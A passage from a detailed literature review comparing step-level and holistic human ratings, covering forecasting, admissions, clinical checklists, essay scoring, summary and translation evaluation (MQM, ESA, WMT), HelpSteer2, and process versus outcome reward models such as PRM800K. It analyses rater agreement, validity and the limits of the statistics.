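| Rises and falls together | 120.4 | 111.7 | 124.4 | 97.9 |
| Moves in opposite directions | 45.4 | 59.1 | 19.2 | 17.6 |

When demand for the products rose and fell together, adding forecasts from two different people reduced the error by 10% compared with a direct forecast. Adding two forecasts from the same person reduced it by only 3%, which was not statistically significant. One person's errors on the two products tended to be in the same direction, so they cancelled less. This supports the earlier calculation that rotating raters can matter more than collecting extra ratings.

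The result reversed when demand for the two products moved in opposite directions. Total demand was then nearly steady and easy to forecast, but demand for each product still swung widely. People's forecasts followed the swings, and their mistakes did not cancel. The summed forecasts had more than twice the error of the direct forecast. The error was still about 39 among students who could see the total that their two forecasts implied. This condition had only two sets of demand data, compared with six for the others, but the difference is large.

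A written answer can also be easier to judge as a whole than in parts. A rater who knows that the rice should cost £1.50 can immediately reject an answer of 15p, but a rater who scores each of the answer's five steps could misjudge any of them.

*Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) examines two ways a university can divide a large number of applications among evaluators. Each evaluator can score every attribute of a few applications, or one attribute, such as the essay, of a larger number. In both cases, a formula combines the attribute scores. The study calls the first arrangement "holistic", although no evaluator gives an overall score.

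An evaluator who sees more applicants should get a better idea of what counts as a high score. To test this, the researchers showed 200 online workers either 5 or 20 applicants' scores on a single attribute and asked which fifth of the full pool each applicant belonged to. Workers who saw 5 scores were wrong by an average of 1.14 fifths, and those who saw 20 were wrong by 0.84. The five scores shown to the first group were also the last five shown to the second group, whose average error on them was 0.74.

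This experiment used only numbers, so it shows that people learn a scale from examples, but not how well they judge essays or references. The advantage also applies more naturally to attributes than to steps. Someone who rates the clarity of 200 answers can learn what clear answers look like, but the fourth step of one answer may have nothing in common with the fourth step of the next.

Wang and colleagues studied efficiency and bias with simulations and mathematics rather than human evaluators. Someone who reads complete applications can skip the second attribute when the first is poor. In their simulation, skipping it saved a lot of work with little loss of accuracy when the two attributes were highly correlated. Raters who stop at the first error in a solution save work in a similar way.

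Dividing the attributes among evaluators also spreads out the effect of a biased one. Suppose there are two evaluators and two equally important attributes, and one evaluator gives zero to everyone from a disadvantaged group. If the evaluators divide the applications, about half the group scores zero and the rest are unaffected. If they divide the attributes, everyone in the group loses half their score, so the group's best applicant wins only if they are more than twice as good as the best applicant from outside it. Wang and colleagues prove that, for this extreme bias and groups of equal size, dividing the attributes picks the best applicant more often than dividing the applications only if the chance of such a large lead is above 25%. When the bias affects just one of the two attributes, dividing the attributes is at least as accurate as dividing the applications.

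### Checklists and overall ratings in medicine

The closest equivalent to step ratings in this literature is the checklist used in clinical skills examinations. An examiner ticks off actions as a trainee performs them during a procedure. Examiners can instead use a global rating scale to make broader judgments of the performance.

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies that used both formats to rate a total of 1,819 trainees in simulated procedures. Average inter-rater reliability did not clearly differ between checklists (.81, 95% confidence interval .75 to .85) and global scales (.78, .71 to .83). Trainees' global scores were more consistent from one test station to another. The two formats usually distinguished levels of training about equally well, and when they differed, the global scale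 typically did better.

The global scales had an average of six items, so many were short lists of attributes rather than single holistic judgments. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same examiner completed both the checklist and the global scale, so either could have influenced the other. The review therefore supports the modest conclusion that examiners who make a few broad judgments can agree about as well as those who tick off an average of 19 actions.

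Individual studies disagree on whether checklists are more reliable than global ratings. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, 144 trainee doctors received a checklist score, a score on nine competencies and a global rating. The global rating correlated at .85 with the competency score but only .19 with the checklist, and the researchers considered the checklist the weakest of the three because of its poor reliability. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound with 45 physicians, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating, possibly because its items had five levels instead of the usual yes or no. Developers could also add levels to step labels, although intermediate levels make more sense for the quality of an explanation than for the truth of an equation.

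Ilgen and colleagues note that checklists can also reward thoroughness over competence. A trainee who performs every minor action may outscore an expert who skips some, just as a padded answer earns a high total when correct steps are counted.

### Essays

*Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) compared two groups of seven raters who scored short texts by 1,365 German eighth-graders. One group marked each text on 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as grammar, coherence and whether it included the main arguments. The other gave an overall impression on a five-level scale and rated content, style and correctness in separate rounds.

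Agreement on single criteria was mediocre, with a median kappa of .46. Adding up all 14 criteria raised the reliability to .73, but the single overall rating was almost as reliable, at .69. If the criteria had all measured the same quality with independent errors, the sum's reliability would have been about .92. The gain was much smaller, so the criteria measured partly different things, their errors were correlated, or both. The raters had about 80 hours of training for each scoring system, and untrained people might not do so well.

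Overall impressions and summed ratings were similarly reliable, but they weighted content and language differently. After correction for noise, overall impressions on four of the tasks correlated at .94 to .98 with ratings of content, but at only .65 to .76 with ratings of correctness. The unweighted sum gave 5 of its 14 points to language, regardless of how much language faults mattered to a reader.

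In *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, Han and Huang (2017) had ten raters at a Turkish university score 36 English essays as a whole, then score them three weeks later on five weighted criteria. They analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, which separates the variation due to the essays, the raters and other sources. With proper training, the overall scores were as reliable as the criterion-based ones. All the raters used the overall scale first, so they had already read the essays when they applied the criteria. Instructors had also chosen essays of high, medium and low quality, which makes it easier for any method to look reliable.

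Han and Huang describe an experiment by Barkaoui in which 60 raters scored 24 essays. Raters agreed with each other more when they gave overall scores, but individual raters, especially novices, were more self-consistent when they scored separate criteria. Agreement between raters matters more when many people share the labelling.

The review also contains evidence in favour of scoring criteria separately. Russikoff found that when raters gave overall scores to essays by second-language writers, they focused on language errors. After scoring the same essays by criterion, the raters were surprised by how strong the content and organisation were. Agreement between the overall scores could not have revealed this problem, because the same errors may have distracted all the raters.

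### From attributes to steps

Decomposition is most likely to help when each part is easier to judge than the whole, when rating errors on different parts are not strongly correlated, and when a suitable formula combines the ratings. The first condition often holds for calculations, because checking one line takes less skill than assessing a long solution. It holds less often for essays, where the quality of a sentence depends on its purpose in the argument. Giving different steps to different raters can weaken the correlation between errors.

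None of these experiments had people label every line of a written solution and then compared the total with an overall judgment. The attribute studies show how noisy people's ratings are and how much a consistent formula helps. They are of little use for judging the effects of length and order, which matter for steps but not for a fixed list of attributes.

Even checklists differ from step ratings, because experts write the list before the trainee begins. A trainee who omits a listed action loses points, and adding unnecessary actions earns none. Step raters usually score whatever steps the AI system has written, so omissions aren't penalized and padding can raise the total. A developer could instead write a list of required steps for each question. But as Ilgen and colleagues point out about medical checklists, every task then needs its own list, and someone has to validate each one.

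MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a small trial before choosing a method, in which people make both direct and decomposed estimates and the researcher uses the direct method if its estimates are less spread out. In their own data, this rule would have led a researcher to choose direct estimates of car accidents, which were closer together than the decomposed ones. But the middle half of the direct estimates lay between about 100,000 and 1.5 million, and the correct answer was 24.1 million. A trial for a reward model would therefore need some answers whose quality is already known.

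## Rater agreement on model outputs

Summaries are convenient for comparing ratings of parts with ratings of the whole because they consist of separate claims. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for long summaries, typically 150 words or more. They first surveyed 162 papers on such summaries and found only 44 in which people had rated the summaries. In 37 of the 44, raters judged the whole summary at once, and only 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

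### Clauses and whole summaries

The researchers then obtained both kinds of rating for the same 120 summaries, some written by people and some by AI models. The summaries came from two collections, SQuALITY (science fiction stories) and PubMed (biomedical papers). Raters judged only faithfulness, meaning whether the source text supports everything in the summary.

For the clause ratings, the researchers split each sentence at conjunctions and punctuation, and three raters marked every clause as supported or unsupported. A rater's score for a summary was the percentage of its clauses that the rater marked as supported. For the whole-summary ratings, three raters each gave the summary a single score. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the three raters' scores for a summary, on a 100-point scale.

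| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Averaged clause ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the sources of summaries in the same order. This is a weak test because each collection had only three sources (human writers and two models), and random scores would match a given order of three one time in six.

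A smaller spread doesn't by itself make scores more reliable, since averaging can also shrink the real differences between summaries. Krishna and colleagues got better evidence by repeatedly resampling the raters and recalculating the correlations between human scores and those from automatic scoring programs. On PubMed, the uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.15 with clause ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Compressing a scale leaves correlations unchanged, so the noise probably fell relative to the differences between summaries.

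Splitting the summaries into clauses may not fully explain the higher agreement, because the raters and the scales also differed. The whole-summary ratings for SQuALITY came from an earlier study, in which people who had helped create the collection scored summaries from 1 to 100. The clause raters were freelancers who had scored at least 85% on a test with planted errors. For PubMed, the researchers hired three new people to rate whole summaries from 0 to 5. The smallest disagreement on that scale is equivalent to 20 points out of 100.

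The clause scores were also averaged rather than summed, so length alone didn't raise a summary's score, though padding it with safe clauses could. If 8 of a summary's 10 clauses are supported, adding ten more supported clauses raises its score from 80 to 90. One model, LongT5, scored higher than the human writers on PubMed because it copied so much of its wording from the source, and it scored below them once the researchers limited copying.

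Raters may not need to label every clause. Scores from a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in much the same order as scores from the full set, with a Kendall's τ between 0.78 and 0.89. This statistic is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so roughly nine pairs in ten matched. However, the test favored agreement because the half-set was part of the full set, and because each rater labelled a different random half, so the three raters together covered about seven clauses in eight. Using half the clauses also increased the spread between raters by 30% to 40%.

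These results measure agreement between raters. In a separate test of validity, the researchers planted errors in 50 clauses and left 50 others unchanged. Raters labelled 93% of the clauses correctly. In a similar test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 62%, when guessing would have scored 50%, so dividing a summary into clauses doesn't make the task easy enough for everyone. Nobody rated the altered summaries as wholes, so it remains unknown which method is more accurate.

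### Adding up translation errors

Machine translation researchers have the longest experience with summed error ratings, much of it from WMT, an annual conference whose organisers have people rate competing translation systems. From 2017, WMT mainly used direct assessment, in which a rater gives each segment (a sentence or paragraph) a single score from 0 to 100.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces that score with a list of errors. The rater highlights each error and records its category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. A formula then adds up the penalties. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that became standard:

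| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A segment with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced quotation mark scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1, and lower scores are better. Raters marked at most five errors per segment, which limited the totals for long segments.

Freitag and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. This criterion is sensible for comparing systems, but it doesn't test whether readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

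Professional translators used MQM to rate translations from the 2020 WMT campaign, ten versions from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. They rated the human translations above all the machine ones in both language pairs, which WMT's direct assessments had not done. Linguists had produced one of the human translations into German by paraphrasing existing translations as much as possible. It ranked last of ten in WMT's adjusted scores but third under MQM.

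The raters had changed along with the method, so summing errors may not explain all of the improvement. WMT had used crowd workers for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. When a separate group of professionals gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6, they also ranked the human translations first. Their ranking of the ten German versions matched the MQM ranking except that two adjacent versions were swapped. Most of the improvement in how systems were ranked therefore seems to come from using professionals.

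The two groups of professionals agreed much less on individual segments, with a τ of about 0.5, which means they ordered roughly three pairs in four the same way. This figure is more relevant to reward models, which have to score individual outputs rather than average over thousands of them. But Freitag and colleagues used MQM as their standard, so their study can't show which method was right when the two disagreed. Its evidence that the methods are valid is that professionals using either one preferred human translations, which were probably better than machine translations in 2020.

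The totals also depended on how strict the rater was. For German, the most lenient rater averaged 1.69 penalty points per segment and the harshest averaged 2.45. That gap of 0.76 is nearly 80% of the 0.97 gap between the best and worst machine systems. These differences in strictness had little effect on the rankings because each rater scored all ten versions of each document they were given.

### An overall score after marking the errors

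Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). Raters highlight errors and label each one major or minor, without assigning a category, then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. Researchers can convert each rater's marks into a sum, which allows an unusually direct comparison with that rater's overall score.

A group of bilingual speakers and a group of translators rated English-to-German translations in this way. The researchers compared these ratings with MQM totals that experts had already produced for WMT. The bilingual speakers' overall scores correlated with the experts' totals at τ = 0.227, and their summed penalties at 0.170. For the translators, the correlations were 0.250 and 0.236.

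All these correlations are low and the second difference is small. Still, the standard was itself a sum of penalties, which should have favoured the sums. Unmarked segments probably explain part of the result. The first group marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, so at least 55% of the segments had no marked errors and tied at zero, though a rater giving overall scores could still give one of them 95 and another 75.

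Kocmi and colleagues also tested validity by replacing part of some translations with random words. Each rater saw both the original and the damaged version.

| How often raters | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the original a better score | 86% | 78% |
| Marked fewer errors in the original | 54% | 70% |
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 76% |

ESA raters often lowered their overall score without marking the damage, and summing their marks would have lost that information. MQM raters marked more of the planted errors, but the original outscored the damaged version less often under their summed scores than under the ESA raters' overall scores. Different people used each method. Random words are also much easier to notice than a subtle mistranslation, so the test provides little evidence about small faults.

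There is no sign that marking errors first made the overall ESA scores worse, although people who rated the parts first gave worse overall ratings in Cornelius and Lyness's study of jobs. WMT's direct assessments, from people who had not marked errors, correlated with the experts' totals at 0.209, slightly less than either group's overall ESA scores did. But different raters made those assessments, so it isn't clear that marking errors helped.

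The evidence on agreement is less clear. Two groups' ESA scores correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two sets of MQM scores. But one MQM set came from WMT's experts, who used different software from the new MQM raters and marked more than six times as many errors. When raters repeated the task two months later, ESA was more consistent than MQM by ordinary correlation (0.40 against 0.19) but less consistent by Kendall's τ (0.15 against 0.21).

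Such large differences in the number of marks are a problem for any method that leaves raters to find the errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that highly skilled professional translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA raters had found, while the WMT raters had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Some of the translators' additional marks may reflect taste, but many probably reflect errors that the WMT raters missed. An unmarked passage may be sound, or the rater may have skimmed it. Clause ratings reduce this ambiguity because every clause needs a label.

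### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

By 2025, WMT was using ESA for most languages and MQM for only two pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that correlations between different raters' ESA scores ranged from 0.17 (English to Maasai) to 0.96 (English to Egyptian Arabic). Neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted their agreement.

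The Arabic figure is weak evidence that raters agreed about translation quality. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) estimate that 60% of the Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Raters were instructed to give the wrong variety a zero, so they could agree closely by recognising the variety, even if they disagreed about the quality of the remaining translations.

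Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on MQM and ESA scores with Krippendorff's α, another coefficient that corrects for chance. For most languages and types of text, α was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing tentative conclusions, although they doubt that this threshold is realistic for translation. They suggest that calculating a score from weighted error counts may add variance that raters avoid by choosing a score directly. This is plausible, but their ESA and MQM ratings came from different raters and covered different texts and languages, so the comparison can't confirm it.

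Raters disagree first about where the errors are. When two MQM raters marked the same translations from the 2023 campaign, the overlap between their marks was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The best translation systems make few major errors, so as systems improve, the sum of penalties comes to depend mostly on minor errors, which raters agree on least.

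These agreement measures can't reveal a weakness that all raters share. In the 2025 campaign, literary texts received the highest scores. Kocmi and colleagues note that the organisers had selected most of the other texts for difficulty, but not these. They also suggest that raters looking for errors may reward a translation that is technically clean but loses the author's voice. A translation can lose that voice without any single phrase being wrong, so raters may find nothing to mark.

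For 2026, the organisers switched to contrastive ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text side by side, mark the errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this on Japanese translations by nine AI systems and one professional translator. When raters saw one translation at a time, two people's scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20.0 points. With three on screen, the average difference fell to 17.0 points, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54.

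That 15% fall in disagreement isn't clear evidence of better measurement, because the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also fell by about 17%, from 22.4 points to 18.7. Rankings calculated from part of the data matched the full ranking only slightly better than before, with a τ of 0.813 instead of 0.802. The time saving is easier to defend, although raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. Zouhar and colleagues measured agreement and ranking stability, but didn't compare either version with an independent measure of quality.

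The published data from the 2026 campaign contain about 102,000 rated items and 561,000 marked errors from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026). Each error has a severity but no category. WMT (2026) also uses the overall contrastive ESA scores as its standard for judging automatic scoring programs. Five years after Freitag and colleagues proposed summed penalties as a standard, raters at WMT still mark errors but mostly choose the final score themselves. Cost was one reason for the change, since MQM needs specially trained raters and takes longer.

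### Whole chat replies

Ratings of whole chat replies provide a point of comparison, though quality control can make agreement between raters look higher than it is. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from about 1,000 people for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* project. At least three raters scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

Agreement on helpfulness started at κ = 0.465, rose to 0.706 after quality control and reached 0.791 in the final data. This version of κ weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

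Clearer guidelines probably account for some of the increase. But the company that managed the raters also removed people who often disagreed with the others. When the first three ratings of a reply were far apart, it added two more raters and kept the three ratings that agreed best. Finally, the researchers dropped replies whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, they and the company discarded about half of the ratings.

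Keeping only the most similar ratings can produce agreement from pure noise. Suppose five people toss coins to decide whether an answer is good or bad. At least three of the labels must match, so keeping the three most similar ones gives perfect agreement every time. The effect is smaller in HelpSteer2, which has a five-point scale and used extra raters only for some replies. Even so, its agreement score of 0.706 covers only the ratings that were kept, and two new raters would probably agree less. The filtering could also have removed correct ratings, for example if two people noticed a factual error that three others missed.

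These figures measure only agreement, and they are hard to compare with agreement on clause labels. Krishna and colleagues' three raters had a κ of 0.74 on SQuALITY clauses and 0.53 on PubMed clauses. HelpSteer2's 0.706 falls between the two, but Krishna and colleagues used different raters, asked a simpler question and calculated a different version of κ.

Chat ratings can also apply to each turn or to the whole conversation. In HelpSteer2, about 29% of the prompts had several turns, and raters scored the reply that came next. The guidelines had to clarify whether raters should consider the earlier turns when judging coherence. This ambiguity may have contributed to the low initial agreement on coherence, which was 0.169. Agreement was still only 0.428 in the final data, where nearly all the replies were coherent and there was little variation for raters to agree about.

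Adding up turn ratings raises the same problems as adding up step ratings. An assistant can contradict itself without losing points if raters ignore earlier turns, and a sum of positive ratings favours an assistant that takes six turns to solve a problem over one that solves it in two. A rating of the whole conversation can avoid these problems, but it doesn't identify the turn that went wrong.

### Pass-or-fail labels for generated video

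Raters of generated video have agreed more on pass-or-fail labels than on comparisons. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people passed or failed single videos on a specific quality, such as whether the movements were physically plausible, and also compared pairs of videos. Their agreement (κ) was 0.49 on the pass-or-fail labels and 0.35 on the comparisons.

The difference looks bigger in the raw percentages, 77% and 55%, than in the κ values. The κ values imply chance agreement of about 55% for the pass-or-fail labels and 30% for the comparisons. The comparisons may therefore have had a third option, such as a tie, which would make chance agreement less likely.

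Pass-or-fail labels avoid the hardest comparisons, which are between two videos of similar quality. They also contain less information, because two videos that both pass might differ a great deal. Raters in this test didn't score separate moments of a video, so the result supports asking narrow questions with two possible answers rather than summing scores for each moment.

Lian and colleagues cite two other projects that seem to show a much larger difference, but their figures aren't directly comparable. Raters who answered yes-or-no checklists for VisionReward had a raw agreement of about 89%, while a trial of graded scales for VideoScore had a κ, which corrects for chance, below 0.1. Agreement of 89% would mean a κ of about 0.39 if 90% of the checklist answers were "yes", and 0.78 if the answers were evenly split.

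The checklist probably still did better, but neither figure shows validity.

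## Human step labels in mathematical reasoning

A program can check the final answer to most maths problems, so researchers can test a reward model by counting how often it picks a correct solution from many candidates. Two well-known studies that applied this test to human step labels seem to conflict. Uesato and colleagues found almost no advantage over automatic answer checks, while Lightman and colleagues found a large one the following year.

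### A small set of careful labels

Uesato and colleagues had raters look for the first major mistake in each solution to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second criterion resembles regret because it depends on whether the solver can still reach the correct solution without undoing the step.

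Only 21 of 91 candidate raters passed a test that required them to locate the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers had a fifth of the training solutions labelled twice, then discarded all the work of four raters whose agreement rate was below 75%. Discarding this work and removing ambiguous problems reduced the data by about 20%, leaving 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels. Each solution's six or so labels came from a single mark at the first mistake, so the set contains less human judgment than the number of labels suggests.

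At first the researchers also asked raters to write a corrected version of the faulty step. They gave this up because they couldn't explain the task precisely enough and had no easy way to measure agreement on the corrections.

After the cleaning, raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time (κ = 0.915). When raters later judged whether whole solutions were free of mistakes, they agreed 87% of the time, but κ was only 0.34. Most of those solutions had no mistakes, so two raters would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

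The figures for agreement on steps and on whole solutions aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of solutions. The training solutions included many with wrong answers, where the mistake is often obvious. The solutions in the later task all had right answers, so any mistake in them was likely to be subtle. The researchers also measured the 92% on the same solutions they had used to remove the least consistent raters. Some of the marks were doubtful too. The researchers looked at five randomly chosen solutions that had right answers but that a rater had marked as faulty, and they would have passed one of them, where the rater had objected to a blank line.

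To test the reward models, Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem. They chose the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score, then the highest-scoring solution that gave that answer. The table compares this method with taking the most common answer. The last column covers only solutions with the right answer. Its ranges run from the share in which both raters saw a mistake to the share in which at least one did.

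| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

Both reward models helped a great deal, but the differences between them were tiny. The gap in final answers was about nine of 1,319 problems. The gap in reasoning was about two of the 200 solutions that raters checked for each method, far smaller than the disagreement between raters. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset, the PRM led to slightly more wrong answers than the ORM (67.7% against 65.4%).

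The comparison between human and automatic labels was uneven. The ORM learned from about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of 7,118 problems, which a program had labelled by checking the answers. Because human data were scarce, the researchers started the PRM from the finished ORM and then trained it on the 1,560 human-labelled solutions. The experiment therefore measures what a little human labelling adds to a great deal of answer checking, and can't show how good a PRM trained on human labels alone would be.

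The ORM was also more accurate on individual steps than its training would suggest. Its training labels marked every step of a failed solution as incorrect, including the sound steps before the mistake. Yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and labels of the kind it was trained on only 77% of the time. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since no model can reliably tell from sound early steps that a mistake will follow. But the pattern was similar on the last step alone, where the two kinds of label differ only if faulty reasoning has reached the right answer.

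Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may not apply outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result. In maths, faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, so checking the answer reveals a lot indirectly about the steps.

### How OpenAI built PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, on the harder MATH problems, and released them as the PRM800K dataset. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, nearly 50 times as many solutions as Uesato and colleagues had.

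The detailed labelling instructions were stricter than the summary in the paper's main text. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computations in it had to be easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so a correct calculation could get a negative label if it was too hard to check. Raters therefore separated correctness from progress, but this distinction had little effect on the final scores because the researchers counted neutral steps as positive when they used the PRM.

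In the first phase, which produced only about 5% of the data, raters judged several alternative versions of each step and could write their own if all the versions were bad. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress on the problem. In the second phase, raters read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

Each rater in the second phase first had to label 30 test questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds of work and removed raters whose quality fell too far. These checks compare raters with the researchers, not with one another, so they screen out careless work but would miss a misreading that raters and researchers shared.

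Raters saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution. Only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in the right answer, so a rater usually knew there was a mistake before reading the first line. This probably made the labels more accurate, but it also means they are not purely judgments of steps and are weak evidence of how well people would label steps in problems whose answers nobody knows. The argument that step labels cost no more than whole-solution labels is about problems of that kind.

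### Choosing from 1,860 solutions

The main test used 500 MATH problems kept out of training, with up to 1,860 solutions to each. The PRM chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM was well ahead of both. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

This growth matters because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the PRM's did not. The PRM still accepted a wrong solution to a problem in which Alice moves a ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then returns one at random. The solution counted five ways for Bob to return a ball of the same colour, one for each colour, but Bob would have two such balls to choose from each time.

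Lightman and colleagues also tested questions from recent exams, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. Each method chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Problems | PRM | ORM | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
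| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM leads the ORM by about 21 problems overall. Most of that lead comes from the AP exams, which are for secondary-school students taking university-level courses. On the AMC mathematics competitions, the lead is only three or four problems. The ORM did worse than choosing the most common answer on all three AP exams, so it was a weak baseline there.

Several differences besides human labelling could explain the PRM's lead. The ORM learned from 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem. Its training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's and shared no solutions with it. The PRM learned mainly from wrong-answer solutions that an earlier version of the model had scored highly.

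That selection suits step labels much better than whole-solution labels. If 14% of solutions are right, a label of "right" or "wrong" contains about 0.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each wrong solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, a label that also identifies the step with the first mistake contains about 3.4 bits. Training an ORM on the same solutions would therefore have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers tried adding randomly chosen solutions to the training data, but the resulting ORM was no better than their original one.

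Stopping at the first mistake makes step labels more similar to whole-solution labels. A step rater and an accurate whole-solution rater both report whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step rater adds only the location of the first one. But the ORM's labels came from a program that checks answers, so they also differ from the step labels whenever bad reasoning produces a right answer.

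### A large PRM in place of the raters

Labelling the same solutions in several ways would have been expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM as the rater in a smaller experiment. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three series of reward models on identical sets of these solutions:

- One learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first mistake.
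- Another learned whether the large PRM considered every step correct, with no information about where any mistake was.
- The last learned from automatic checks of the final answer.

The researchers counted a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. They set the threshold this low because the model tended to rate steps too favorably.

When each reward model chose from 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Training on the large PRM's whole-solution verdicts also worked noticeably better than training on answer checks, presumably because the verdicts did not reward bad reasoning that reached the right answer. The step labels and whole-solution verdicts came from the same source and covered the same solutions, so the gap between them is strong evidence that the location of a mistake is useful to a reward model.

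The experiment is less informative about holistic human judgment, because the large PRM's label for a whole solution was computed by a rule from its own step labels, so it added no information and had the same errors. Neither Lightman and colleagues nor Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on people's judgments of whole solutions.

Lightman and colleagues also used the large PRM as the rater to test the selection of convincing wrong solutions. They estimate that labelling a solution selected this way was about 2.6 times as useful as labelling a random one. When collecting the human labels, they had also retrained the PRM between rounds. Retraining was unstable in the small experiment and brought no improvement, so it may have been unnecessary in the original project.

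The same experiment suggests why the two studies got different results. Reward models trained on few step labels performed about as well as those trained on many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had data of roughly that kind. With more step labels, the step-trained models did better. This explanation is plausible, but Lightman and colleagues also used a more capable base model and harder problems. Most solutions to harder problems contain an error somewhere, so marking one "wrong" without explanation is less informative.

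### When totals are enough

An ORM is trained on labels that mark a solution as wrong without marking the wrong step, so it has to infer where the error is. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether this is a fundamental handicap or only a weakness of current training methods. They assume that each outcome is the sum of hidden step rewards and that the learner is given only the total. The learner then uses least squares to find the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals.

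They prove that the learner can use these rewards to estimate the average total of a different policy with an error of at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

with high probability. H is the number of steps, n is the number of sequences in the data, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the data contain that action in that situation.

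Importantly, C compares single steps rather than whole sequences. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always takes the better option takes it twice as often as the data do at each step, so C is 2. But it produces its sequence of 20 choices about a million times (2²⁰) as often as the data do, so an analysis based on whole sequences would need far more data.

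Totals can expose errors in individual steps when many different openings lead to the same situation and many different endings follow from it. If the learner overrates one step by a point and underrates the next by a point, the total is still right. But the data combine openings and endings in different ways, and errors that vary from one opening to another can't cancel in every combination. An error that is the same for every opening can cancel, but it is harmless because it leaves every total correct.

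Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Those factors can be large. With C fixed, the bound requires eight times as much data when the number of steps doubles, and a thousand times as much when it rises from 10 to 100.

The result extends to Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole sequences, which are closer to the holistic judgments used for chat assistants. The bound then includes a factor of e^(2V), where V is the range of possible totals. This factor is about 400 when V is 3 and about 160,000 when V is 6. When one output is much better than another, raters almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

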